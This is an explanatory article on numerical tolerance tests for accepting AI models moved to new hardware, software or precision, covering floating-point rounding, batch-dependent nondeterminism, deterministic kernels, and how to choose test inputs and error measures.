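# Numerical tolerance tests for accepting a re-implemented AI model

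## What the test compares and what it is meant to show

A numerical tolerance test checks an AI model that engineers have moved to new hardware, rewritten in another programming language or stored at lower precision. They run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare their numerical outputs, and accept the new version if no difference exceeds a limit they fixed beforehand, called the *tolerance*. The old version, whose behaviour somebody has already checked, is the *reference implementation*. The new version, including its software, number format and hardware, is the *target implementation*. Engineers use the test because comparing two lists of numbers is faster than checking a model's behaviour from scratch.

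Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) tested a typical move in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*. They trained a small image classifier to sort photographs into ten classes, such as airplane and bird, and ran it on Raspberry Pi boards, which are cheap single-board computers. On one board, they changed only the software component that does the arithmetic. The output numbers changed on all 1,000 test images, but the labels all stayed the same. They also *quantized* the model, storing its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32, and this version gave a different label on 27 of the 1,000 images.

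### From weights to a decision

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes each node as multiplying its inputs by constants, adding the results and often applying a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The constants are called *weights*. During training, developers feed the network large amounts of data and adjust the weights until its outputs are as close as possible to the expected ones.

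The last layer of an image classifier produces one number per class, the *output scores*. A function called softmax turns these into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 4.0 for airplane, 1.5 for automobile and 0.0002 for bird become about 91%, 7% and 2%. The classifier outputs the class with the largest value, here airplane.

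The same weights can give different scores on two machines because computers round after each step and may perform the steps in different orders. Quantization also changes the weights themselves. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) explains that phones have too little memory, computing power and energy to run server-trained models directly, so developers convert the models to a mobile format and commonly reduce their precision in the process.

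### The usual test, worked with numbers

The usual test applies one inequality to each output number in turn:

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|

Here a comes from the target implementation, b comes from the reference, atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol is a relative one. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, has a function that applies this test, as does *torch.testing*, the testing module of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building neural networks. The relative term makes the allowance grow with the size of b, which suits arithmetic that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. When b is zero, the relative term is also zero, so the absolute term sets the allowance.

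Suppose the target gives 4.00003, 1.50001 and 0.000205 where the reference gave 4.0, 1.5 and 0.0002. NumPy's default is an rtol of 10⁻⁵ with an atol of 10⁻⁸. PyTorch's default for 32-bit numbers is an rtol of 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ with an atol of 10⁻⁵. In millionths, the comparison comes out like this:

| Class | Difference | Allowed at rtol 10⁻⁵, atol 10⁻⁸ | Allowed at rtol 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, atol 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
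| Airplane | 30 | 40.01 (pass) | 15.2 (fail) |
| Automobile | 10 | 15.01 (pass) | 11.95 (pass) |
| Bird | 5 | 0.012 (fail) | 10.0003 (pass) |

The whole output fails if any one number in it fails, so both sets of defaults reject this target, each because of a different score. Both versions of the model still predict airplane.

The reference has to go in the place of b because the relative tolerance is a percentage of b. With a relative tolerance of 10% and no absolute tolerance, a target value of 9 passes against a reference of 10, where the allowance is 1, but a target value of 10 fails against a reference of 9, where the allowance is 0.9. The NumPy documentation also warns against using the default atol for values far below one, because it Counts 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 as close even though one is twice the other. A re-implemented model could therefore double the probability of a very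 rare event and still pass.

Engineers set the tolerance in one of three ways. They can base it on rounding noise. PyTorch's developers do this by setting a default for each number format, so a score of 4 may differ by 0.064 in the 16-bit format bfloat16 but by only 0.000015 in 32 bits. Engineers can also follow custom. In the forum thread *What is the mathematical terms or idea for torch.isclose?*, a user who wanted a document justifying the values 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ learned that they came from NumPy, which had used them since roughly its first version. Or engineers can derive the tolerance from a safety requirement. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) does this for a helicopter weight estimator. The requirements allowed a difference of 0.008, and the 32-bit version on the embedded processor differed by at most 0.0000007.

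A tolerance is connected to what the model is for only if it comes from a requirement. Loosening it until the failures stop may not even work. Li (2025), in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning*, made 168 comparisons at each of four absolute tolerances. At both one millionth and one ten-thousandth, 120 passed, and at one thousandth, 124 passed. Li attributes the failures mainly to fine-grained numerical noise, but a tolerance a thousand times looser let only four more comparisons pass. That result fits better with the other causes Li lists, such as operations that the new software only partly supports.

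### Four claims that people rest on a pass

People use a passed test to support claims of very different strength:

- the outputs are close on the inputs tested;
- the outputs are close on every input the system will meet;
- the decisions are the same;
- the system is as safe as before.

Passing the test is nearly enough to show that the two implementations' outputs are close on the tested inputs, and the test catches gross faults. *An Empirical Study towards Characterizing Deep Learning Development and Deployment* (2019) reports an image that one framework's version of a model labelled 0, with a top score of 5.76, and another framework's version labelled 8, with a top score of 4.97. The score for label 0 must have dropped by at least 0.79, which no sensible tolerance would allow. The tester must also know that the target implementation actually ran. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra requested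 a particular arithmetic component, got no error message, and later found from the logs that the software had used the ordinary component instead. They had compared the ordinary component with itself, so they rejected the runs as evidence.

Two networks are *ε-equivalent* on a stated region of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in that region. To infer ε-equivalence from a sample, engineers need either a proof or a good argument that the sample represents the inputs the system will meet in use. Albarghouthi points out that demanding agreement on all possible images is too strict, since most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and proposes a region of slightly brighter or darker variants around a finite set of real images. Valot and colleagues compared their helicopter models on the existing test set "for the sake of simplicity" and left a sound proof of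 the bound to future work.

A converted model can give the same label as the original on every test input and still disagree with it often on other inputs. *An Empirical Study of Challenges in Converting Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a small digit recogniser whose labels on the ordinary test images did not change after conversion to Apple's Core ML format. On images deliberately altered to fool the original network, the original and converted versions disagreed 92% of the time. This was a poor conversion, with scores already off by 0.014 on average, and few systems meet inputs built to deceive them.

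Two networks with close outputs can still make different decisions. To conclude that they have *top-1 equivalence*, meaning that they choose the same class on every input in a region, one must also assume that no numerical difference is large enough to change the decision. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) states this condition in terms of the gap between the leading classes. Differences that have no visible effect when the gap is wide can change the answer when it is narrow. The average size of the differences is a weak guide to whether labels will change. In the Core ML conversions, one version of the image network VGG had scores off by 0.13 on average and no changed labels, while another had scores off by only 0.00007 on average and 0.37% of its labels changed.

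The code that runs after the network must also behave identically. Li describes an object detector whose scores agreed to within 0.00001 on two processors. A later step sorts the candidate boxes and discards overlapping ones. The two processors put the boxes in different orders, so the detector output different objects until it was given a fixed sorting rule.

Two models can have nearly the same overall accuracy and still make different decisions on individual inputs, so comparing accuracy does not replace comparing decisions. In the 2022 conversion study, the accuracy of the image network ResNet-18 went from 85.99% to 86.01%, but 0.70% of its labels differed from the original's. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, ran identical model files on a Mac and on an embedded board of the sort a drone could carry. The same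 one of two language models performed better on both machines, but individual answers to questions about drone missions differed reproducibly between the machines.

The claim about safety needs the most supporting argument, because safety is a property of the whole system. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) splits the argument into three steps. Engineers first show that the network has some property. They then show that the property still holds when they add the code that prepares the inputs and interprets the outputs. Last, they show that the complete program is safe if the network and this code together have that property. A tolerance test bears only on the first step. The other two carry over to the target if the surrounding code is the same and uses the network in the same way.

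That premise can fail even when every label agrees. Some systems use the scores themselves, for instance to raise an alarm when confidence drops or to flag unusual inputs, and Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra note that all such components inherit the numerical drift. Timing can also change, which a comparison of output values does not measure. Michelson and colleagues measured roughly 4 to 17 seconds per question on the drone board, and a correct instruction to turn back may arrive too late to help.

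### Equivalent and safe are different properties

The comparison is meant to show that evidence gathered on the original model still applies to the re-implemented one. In aviation, the target implementation must keep the properties that engineers verified on the trained model, a requirement called *semantics preservation*. Valot and colleagues explain that if it does, engineers need not repeat that verification on the aircraft's computer. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) took the draft aviation standard to mean that the embedded computer should reproduce the trained model's execution exactly. Valot and colleagues consider that a very hard constraint and accept a difference, provided the target still meets every accuracy bound that the trained model met.

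The method has two independent parts. One team checks the trained model against the true answers and keeps some margin in reserve. Another team checks that the re-implemented model stays close to the trained one. The second check takes less work because it doesn't need the true answers, but for the same reason it can't find a mistake that both versions share. For example, the small classifier on the Raspberry Pi boards was right on 63.4% of its test images. A bit-identical copy would pass at a tolerance of zero and still be wrong on the same 36.6%.

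The reference records only what an earlier version of the model did, which may not be correct, but no better standard of correct behaviour is available. Albarghouthi argues that nobody can write down mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so a full proof of correctness for an image recogniser is unrealistic. A target can also differ from the reference without being less accurate. The converted ResNet-18's accuracy did not fall, so it must have corrected at least as many errors as it introduced. Neither the accuracy figure nor a tolerance test can show whether the new errors were more dangerous than the old ones.

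When a converted model failed to reproduce the original's probabilities on a fixed set of inputs, Michelson and colleagues recorded a failed conversion and drew no conclusion about how well the model makes decisions.

Evidence carries over to a re-implementation only from the version that engineers examined, which may not be the version they use as the reference. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that most published proofs about neural networks concern a copy exported to an exchange format, while their authors assume that the guarantees extend to the original. Many proof tools also treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers. Researchers have found inputs on which a network running in ordinary rounded arithmetic breaks a guarantee that such a tool had proved.

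## Why two implementations differ, and when to demand identical results

Computers store most weights and scores as *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two that sets their size. The usual 32-bit format, single precision, keeps 24 of these digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but not 2²⁴ + 1, which the computer rounds back to 2²⁴. As a result, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1.

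A longer format only moves the problem to larger numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that 64-bit double precision gets the first calculation right but has the same problem at 2⁵³.

In ordinary algebra, the grouping of terms in a sum doesn't change the total, so programmers use whichever grouping runs fastest. One layer of a network can contain thousands of sums, each with thousands of terms, and two machines that group the terms differently will usually get slightly different totals.

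Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained image classifiers on 75 platforms that differed in processor type, number of cores and memory (*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*). The same model and image produced up to 26 different outputs. The predicted labels rarely changed, so the differences did not show up in accuracy figures.

### How large the error in a sum can get

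The standard analysis treats each operation as exact apart from a relative error of at most u, the *unit roundoff*. In single precision u is 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.00000006. In the 16-bit format half precision it is 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. When a computer adds n terms, in any order, the error of the total is at most

nu / (1 − nu) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

as long as nu is below 1. This bound covers the worst case, in which every rounding error has its full size and pushes the total the same way.

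Rounding errors usually cancel in part. In *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, Higham and Mary (2019) prove that if the errors are independent and average zero, the factor nu / (1 − nu) shrinks to about λ√n·u, where λ is a constant the engineer picks. This bound fails with probability at most about 2n·exp(−λ²/2), so a larger λ makes it looser but safer.

For a sum of 4,096 single-precision terms whose absolute values add up to 100, the worst-case error is about 0.024. With λ = 6, the probabilistic bound is about 0.0023, and it fails at most about once in 8,000 sums. Two implementations can err in opposite directions, so their results can differ by up to twice these amounts.

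Suppose also that the positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so that the exact total is 1. PyTorch's default tolerance for 32-bit numbers would then allow a difference of only about 0.00001, and rounding alone could make a correct target implementation fail the test.

Actual errors are often much smaller than either bound. In the lecture slides *Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, Hallman (2020) calls the probabilistic bound slightly pessimistic for random numbers between 0 and 1, but for numbers between −1 and 1 it was far larger than the measured errors.

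The assumptions behind the probabilistic bound can also fail, as Higham and Mary acknowledge. If a single-precision running total has reached 2²⁴ and every further term is 1, each addition leaves the total unchanged and the errors never cancel. In half precision, the same sum of 4,096 terms has no worst-case bound because nu is 2. The probabilistic bound still exists, but it allows an error of about 21.

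The order of the additions also affects the bound. A simple loop puts the first term through 4,095 roundings. Adding the terms in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, puts each term through only 12, which reduces the worst-case error from 0.024 to about 0.00007. Parallel hardware tends to use something like this pairwise order. The target can therefore be more accurate than the reference, but a tolerance test will still treat the whole difference as the target's error.

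Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, extend both bounds to networks, one layer at a time. They show that a network running with rounding gives exactly the output that a slightly altered network would give without rounding. In a layer with n inputs, the alteration changes each weight by a relative amount of at most about

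(n + ℓ/κ) · u

Here ℓ measures the rounding error in the layer's activation function, the simple function it applies to each sum, and κ measures how sensitive that function is to relative changes in its input. The probabilistic version replaces n with λ√n. If the weights and inputs are random with mean zero, a constant replaces n, which helps explain why very large networks can work at low precision.

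Engineers estimate the relative change in the output by multiplying the relative change in the weights by the network's *condition number*, the factor by which a small relative change in the weights can grow by the time it reaches the output. If the measured difference is far larger than this estimate, rounding is an unlikely cause and they should look for a bug. The estimate is weakest where an activation function is nearly flat, because κ is then close to zero and ℓ/κ becomes very large. Beuzeville and colleagues recommend higher precision there.

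Differences do not always grow from layer to layer. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran their Raspberry Pi classifier on 50 images and compared two software components on the same board, layer by layer. On average, the two sets of numbers agreed in the first 2.6 of their 23 stored fraction bits after the first layer, and in the first 15.3 at the output. Later layers replace negative values with zero or keep only the largest of several values, and both steps discard small differences. Part of the improvement may come from the measure, which Schlögl and colleagues define by the worst-matching number in a layer. The output has only ten numbers, far fewer than the first layer, so it has fewer chances of a bad match.

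### Where the differences come from

The number format determines how large each rounding error can be. Moving from single precision to bfloat16, which keeps only 8 significant bits, raises the unit roundoff (the maximum relative error) from 0.00000006 to 0.004. But a coarser format can hide differences between machines. When Schlögl and colleagues converted one classifier to three formats and ran it on a range of processors, they got nine different outputs in single precision, four in double precision and three in half precision.

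Whole numbers avoid the problem because their sums are exact as long as the totals fit in the available bits. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra ran two larger image networks in 8-bit integers on two Raspberry Pi processors that multiply with different instructions. On 500 photographs per network, every output was bit-identical. They expect exceptions on some x86 processors, the family in most PCs and servers, because one common instruction caps intermediate sums at 16 bits. A large sum then differs from the result on a chip without the cap.

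The order of floating-point additions depends on the processor. Modern processors add several numbers with one instruction, and newer ones handle more at a time. Among machines with two cores, Schlögl and colleagues found five groups of processors. Processors within a group gave matching outputs, and the groups followed the width of these instructions. With 32 cores there were only three groups, because each core's share of the work was too small for the widest instructions. The same processor model can therefore give different results in a small cloud machine and a large one.

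Many chips can also calculate a × b + c in a single step, called a *fused multiply-add*, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.61. In separate steps, it rounds the product from 5.6088 to 5.61 and gets 0, while a fused step gives −0.0012. The compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, usually decides which version to use. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that compilers make this choice differently for different hardware.

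Image networks spend much of their time on convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image. Several algorithms compute the same convolution in theory but round at different points. Software for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large models, often measures the speed of the available algorithms just before the first run and uses the fastest. Because it times each one only once, other activity on the machine can change which one measures fastest. Schlögl and colleagues ran one model on the same data 33 times on a single GPU and saw six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs. A target that passes a tolerance test after one start may therefore produce different numbers after the next start.

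Functions such as exp and tanh are another source of difference, since software can only approximate them. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that C's standard mathematical library leaves the exact behaviour of these functions to each implementation. Processors also have approximate instructions. *IsoMoE* (2026) describes software that makes a GPU reproduce a CPU's results bit for bit. No GPU instruction could match one approximate reciprocal instruction on the CPU, so the GPU looks up the CPU's results in a table.

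Rounding can break a mathematical property of even a simple formula. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases as x rises. But Manino and colleagues found that in single precision it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, which a proof about the exact function would not reveal.

A compiler may merge several operations into one routine, which changes where rounding happens. Compiler options can also control how the program handles *subnormal* numbers, which are so close to zero that the format stores them with fewer significant digits. Donaghy and colleagues report that Apple's GPUs replace these numbers with zero, while CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs keep them by default.

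Even with the same format and order of additions, hardware from two manufacturers can produce different results. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that manufacturers round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix multiplication differently. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra note that Nvidia's documentation for cuDNN, its library of neural-network routines, does not guarantee bitwise reproducibility even between generations of Nvidia's own chips.

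The last source of differences is the *batch*, the set of requests that a server processes together. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a language model with 7 billion parameters running in bfloat16. Changes in batch size, number of GPUs and GPU generation shifted its accuracy by up to nine percentage points.

### One prompt, 1,000 runs

An experiment in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) shows how the batch can change a language model's output. The team sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times and generated 1,000 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) each time. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, to zero. At that setting the model always picks the token with the highest score, so in theory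 all 1,000 answers should have been identical.

The team's 1,000 answers included 80 different versions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so a difference in one token can lead to more differences later in the answer.

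The operations that a language model normally uses to generate text add their terms in an order that does not depend on which GPU core finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects a common explanation for why a model's results differ between runs, which was that the cores finish in an unpredictable order and the GPU adds their results as they arrive. When the team multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same in every bit.

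The batch size varied, because it depends on how many other people are using the server. A *kernel* is the routine that performs one operation on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch would leave many cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial totals afterwards. This changes the order of additions for the same request.

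The team replaced these routines with *batch-invariant kernels*, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever the batch size. The hardest case was attention, the operation that combines information from earlier tokens. Ordinary software might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and a different number of pieces in another. The new kernel fixes the piece size at 256, so the split is always three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

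The team measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by having it produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, which is 62% longer than the standard software. Matrix multiplication alone lost about 20% of its speed. The team had made little effort to optimise the batch-invariant code.

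The count of 80 different answers doesn't measure how often the model was wrong. Both birthplaces, for example, are correct, because Queens is part of New York City. Other tests show that the substance of an answer can change as well as its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server running SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, and the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

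The reference implementation may not have one fixed set of outputs, so engineers should first compare it with itself at several batch sizes and after several restarts. If those runs differ by more than the tolerance, the reference itself would fail the test.

### Identical bits or a tolerance

Engineers can avoid choosing a tolerance by demanding bit-identical outputs. Every later step, such as an alarm or a sorting rule, then receives the same numbers as before. Any difference points to a change that somebody has to explain, so the test also reveals faults too small to exceed a tolerance. Thinking Machines Lab criticises the habit of raising the tolerance on a failing test without finding out why it fails.

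To extend the result beyond the tested inputs, engineers need to show that both implementations perform the same operations in the same order with the same rounding, or that they use integer sums that never overflow. This argument covers every input, and the test then checks that the engineers have applied it correctly.

Some uses need exact repetition. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* (2021) gives the example of auditors who want to replay a car control system's decisions, which requires engineers to keep track of every driver version. Donaghy and colleagues trained the language model Open-1B so that anyone can repeat a training step and compare the result bit for bit. They want to rule out hidden training data and backdoors, and they note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

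Identical results also help in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. One program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates, on the assumption that both run the same model. Xin and colleagues found that, with standard software, the two programs gave bit-identical probabilities for only 1% to 48% of tokens. In one of their experiments, training collapsed with standard software but stayed stable with identical arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and could prevent it with either identical arithmetic or a statistical correction for the mismatch.

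On a single type of hardware, the slowdown from requiring identical results has shrunk quickly. Later in September 2025, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reported an average slowdown of 34%, but still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on a shared server, a single request that needed repeatable output forced its whole batch onto slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%.

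Newer systems avoid much of this slowdown. Xin and colleagues keep most of the fast kernels but stop the software from choosing among them based on the batch. Each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as with standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch and increases response time by 5% to 7%. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to fixed shapes and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant software. Speed is therefore a much weaker objection than in 2025, provided the hardware stays the same.

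Identical results are harder to get across different hardware, and batch-invariant kernels do not ensure them. Thinking Machines Lab warns that another GPU or software version may give different values. A deterministic setting does not help either. TensorFlow's selects the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest, but Schlögl and colleagues point out that different GPUs support different algorithms, so the first available one can differ. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) tried an accelerator whose hardware is deterministic by design. Its own runs are repeatable, but there is no reason to expect them to match those of another manufacturer's chip bit for bit.

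To get identical bits everywhere, programmers have to control every source of difference. Donaghy and colleagues use RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions and forbids fused multiply-adds. It also replaces subnormal numbers with zero on all machines, because Apple's GPUs do so anyway and every machine has to match the most limited one. *Verde* (2025), which introduced the library, explains that it also has its own versions of functions such as exp and tanh. *CertiSum* reports that training this way takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as normal. Its own method produced bit-identical training on an AMD and an Nvidia chip, so software written for the purpose can give identical results across manufacturers.

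Most engineers who port a model have a reference that ran on ordinary software. They can rerun the reference with a reproducible library, but its outputs will then differ slightly from those already checked. Or they can make the target copy the reference's original order of operations, as *IsoMoE* does. This requires knowing the exact order, which manufacturers do not always publish.

Engineers can reasonably demand identical results when they move a model to another server with the same hardware and software, or when they run it in integer arithmetic on processors that handle large sums the same way. A difference in either case is probably caused by a fault. Quantization itself changes the outputs, so a quantized model should be required to match only other copies of the same quantized model. The 8-bit classifier gave bit-identical outputs on every Raspberry Pi board, but some of its labels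 differed from the 32-bit version's.

If the number format changes, or floating-point work moves to a different kind of chip, requiring identical results will reject almost every target, including good ones. Engineers then need a tolerance and a reason for its size. Aviation has separate levels for exact and approximate replication.

Some teams may want to run the acceptance test in a deterministic mode and then switch to the faster standard mode for daily use. *LLM-42* observes that deterministic inference is mostly used this way, for debugging and verification. The test result applies only to the deterministic mode. Before relying on it, engineers have to measure how far the standard mode's outputs differ from the deterministic mode's across the batch sizes the server will handle.

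## Choosing the inputs, outputs and error measure

Before running a tolerance test, engineers must choose which inputs to use, which numbers to compare and how to turn thousands of differences into a pass or fail. If they choose poorly, a faulty target implementation can pass at a tolerance that looks strict.

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks in which language models write GPU code. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has models write faster versions of 250 pieces of PyTorch code, from single operations to whole networks. To decide whether to accept a new version, the benchmark runs it and the PyTorch original on five random inputs of a fixed size, then applies the usual inequality to the outputs.

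Du, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Checker*, measured how many faults this test misses. They planted small faults in correct GPU code for 188 of the problems, such as a minus sign in place of a plus or a loop that stops one step early. They counted only the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could expose. With the benchmark's own inputs and absolute and relative tolerances of 0.01, the test missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9%.

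### Which inputs to run

Random numbers are the easiest inputs to generate, and they exercise most of a model's arithmetic at once. In Du and colleagues' experiment, tests with random inputs missed only 8.7% of the faults in ordinary arithmetic. But such tests can miss a fault if all the inputs come from the wrong range. The benchmark's inputs lay between 0 and 1. The activation function ReLU changes only negative values, which it replaces with zero, so a target that leaves out ReLU still passes on these inputs.

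After the first few inputs, drawing more from the same range seems to reveal few new errors. To justify using five inputs, Ouyang and colleagues tested 100 generated programs on five inputs and then on 100 inputs. Fifty programs passed every time and 19 gave wrong values every time. The other 31 failed to compile, crashed or produced an output of the wrong shape. No program passed on some inputs and failed on others.

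The output of some functions hardly depends on the input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a KernelBench task that takes the mean of a softmax. The outputs of a softmax always sum to 1, so their mean is the same for every input.

Input size matters too. GPUs process data in blocks, and the code that handles a partly filled last block never runs if the data divides evenly. Du and colleagues found that the benchmark missed 22.9% of faults at such boundaries. Engineers should include sizes that don't divide evenly into blocks wherever the size can vary in use, as batch sizes and text lengths do.

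The original test set contains realistic inputs and their true answers, so engineers can see whether a changed decision is better or worse. But its developers collected it to measure accuracy, and it may contain few rare or extreme cases, such as the altered images that exposed problems in the converted digit recogniser.

Recordings from real operation add the sizes, noise and odd values that a tidy test set lacks. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark, FlashInfer-Bench, that takes its data from production language-model servers. But recordings contain only what has already happened, so hours of routine driving may include no emergency stop, and the correct answers are usually unlabelled.

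Engineers can also pick inputs near a decision boundary, where a small numerical difference is most likely to change the decision. Testing on these inputs reveals changed decisions quickly but overstates how often they will occur in use. Engineers normally select these inputs using the reference's scores, so the test can miss a fault that affects inputs the reference scored far from the boundary.

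A mixture of input types works better than many inputs of one type. Du and colleagues selected inputs according to which planted faults each one exposed. Two inputs per problem, typically one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness, found 98.0% of the faults, and 94.8% of faults not used in the selection. The ordinary input was necessary because 90 faults showed up only on ordinary inputs. For example, an input that is mostly zeros can fail to expose code that reads the wrong position, because that position usually holds a zero too.

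Extreme inputs can make a correct target fail. Du and colleagues found that when correct code summed 4,096 terms with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by 300 pushed its rounding error past the tolerance. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that a test using widely varied inputs and a 64-bit reference caught all nine faulty programs and passed all 15 correct ones. When Du and colleagues rebuilt this test from its published description, it rejected correct code 107 times. Their version may differ from the original, but the false alarms show why engineers should first try the inputs on an implementation they know is correct.

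### Final outputs, layers and decisions

Final outputs are the natural thing to compare, because every implementation has them and the rest of the system depends on them, but later layers can hide a fault in an earlier one. Du and colleagues also planted faults in 48 whole networks. Between 44% and 49% of the faults in the first half of a network went unnoticed at the output, compared with 39% in the last quarter. The share that went unnoticed was 90% for VGG-19, a plain chain of layers, and 11% for ResNet-18, which repeatedly rescales its numbers. These figures are upper limits, because some planted faults may have no effect on any input.

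Comparing values after every layer can reveal hidden faults and shows where the two implementations first diverge. It takes more work, since fast implementations often merge several layers and never store the values between them. A single tolerance also will not suit every layer. In the Raspberry Pi classifier, the first layer agreed much less closely than the output, although nothing was wrong. Engineers can reduce both problems by feeding the reference's intermediate values into one layer, or one merged group of layers, at a time, so that earlier errors cannot build up or disappear before the comparison.

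Comparing decisions alone is too coarse for finding faults, because a fault can move the target's scores most of the way towards a different label without changing the label. The same fault may change the label on the next input. Comparing the scores reveals this movement. It's best to compare them before the softmax, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to every score. For example, scores of 4.0 and 1.5 give the same probabilities as 14.0 and 11.5. Engineers should still count changed decisions separately.

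An output that averages many values can hide a large fault. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a stricter version of KernelBench, describes a program that the language model Kimi K2.6 wrote to average an error measure over about a billion predictions. The program paired the predictions with the wrong targets, but because both were random, the average hardly changed and the program passed even the stricter test.

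### Average, maximum and relative error

Suppose two targets each produce 1,000 numbers and the tolerance is 0.001:

| Target | Differences from the reference | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0005 on every number | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| B | 0.5 on one number, none on the other 999 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

A test of the average accepts both targets, while a test of the maximum rejects B. Averaging signed differences is even less informative, because errors of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel to zero.

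The maximum error can rise but never fall as engineers add inputs, so a re-implemented model that passes on 100 inputs may fail on 10,000. The maximum also doesn't show whether one output number is wrong or all of them are. A good report bases the verdict on the maximum and also includes the average error and the input that produced the maximum.

An absolute tolerance fails when the correct outputs are close to zero. If they are 0.002, 0.005 and 0.001 and the tolerance is 0.01, a re-implementation that always returns zero passes. Adding a relative tolerance doesn't help, because the usual inequality adds the two tolerances together, which only makes the allowance larger.

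One KernelBench problem applies softmax to rows of 393,216 numbers, so the average correct output is about 0.0000025, some 4,000 times smaller than a tolerance of 0.01. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) examined 60 problems in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* and found that an output of all zeros passed on four of them at that tolerance and on two at 0.0001.

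Dividing each difference by its own reference value causes the opposite problem, because some reference values are almost zero. When Agarwal and colleagues tried a version of this, three correct programs appeared to be wrong by a factor of 10¹¹. They now divide by the size of the whole output and require

‖a − b‖ / ‖b‖ < 0.02 and max|a − b| / max|b| < 0.05

where a is the target's output, b is the reference's, and ‖b‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in b. An output of all zeros scores exactly 1 on both measures and fails. The first measure alone could miss a single large error: if a million outputs should all be 1 and one of them is 2, it comes to only 0.001. The second measure comes to 1 and catches the error.

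Both conditions can still miss a large relative error in a small output when another output is much larger. If the largest probability is 0.9, the probability of a rare event could rise from 0.0002 to 0.01 and satisfy both. An output that matters for safety therefore needs its own tolerance.

If the reference is numerically unstable, comparisons with it are unreliable whichever error measure is used. Du and colleagues found a KernelBench network whose official 32-bit outputs differ by up to 0.74 from the same calculation in 64 bits. A correct target could fail against that reference, so it's worth running the reference at higher precision before comparing anything with it.

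### Two published comparisons

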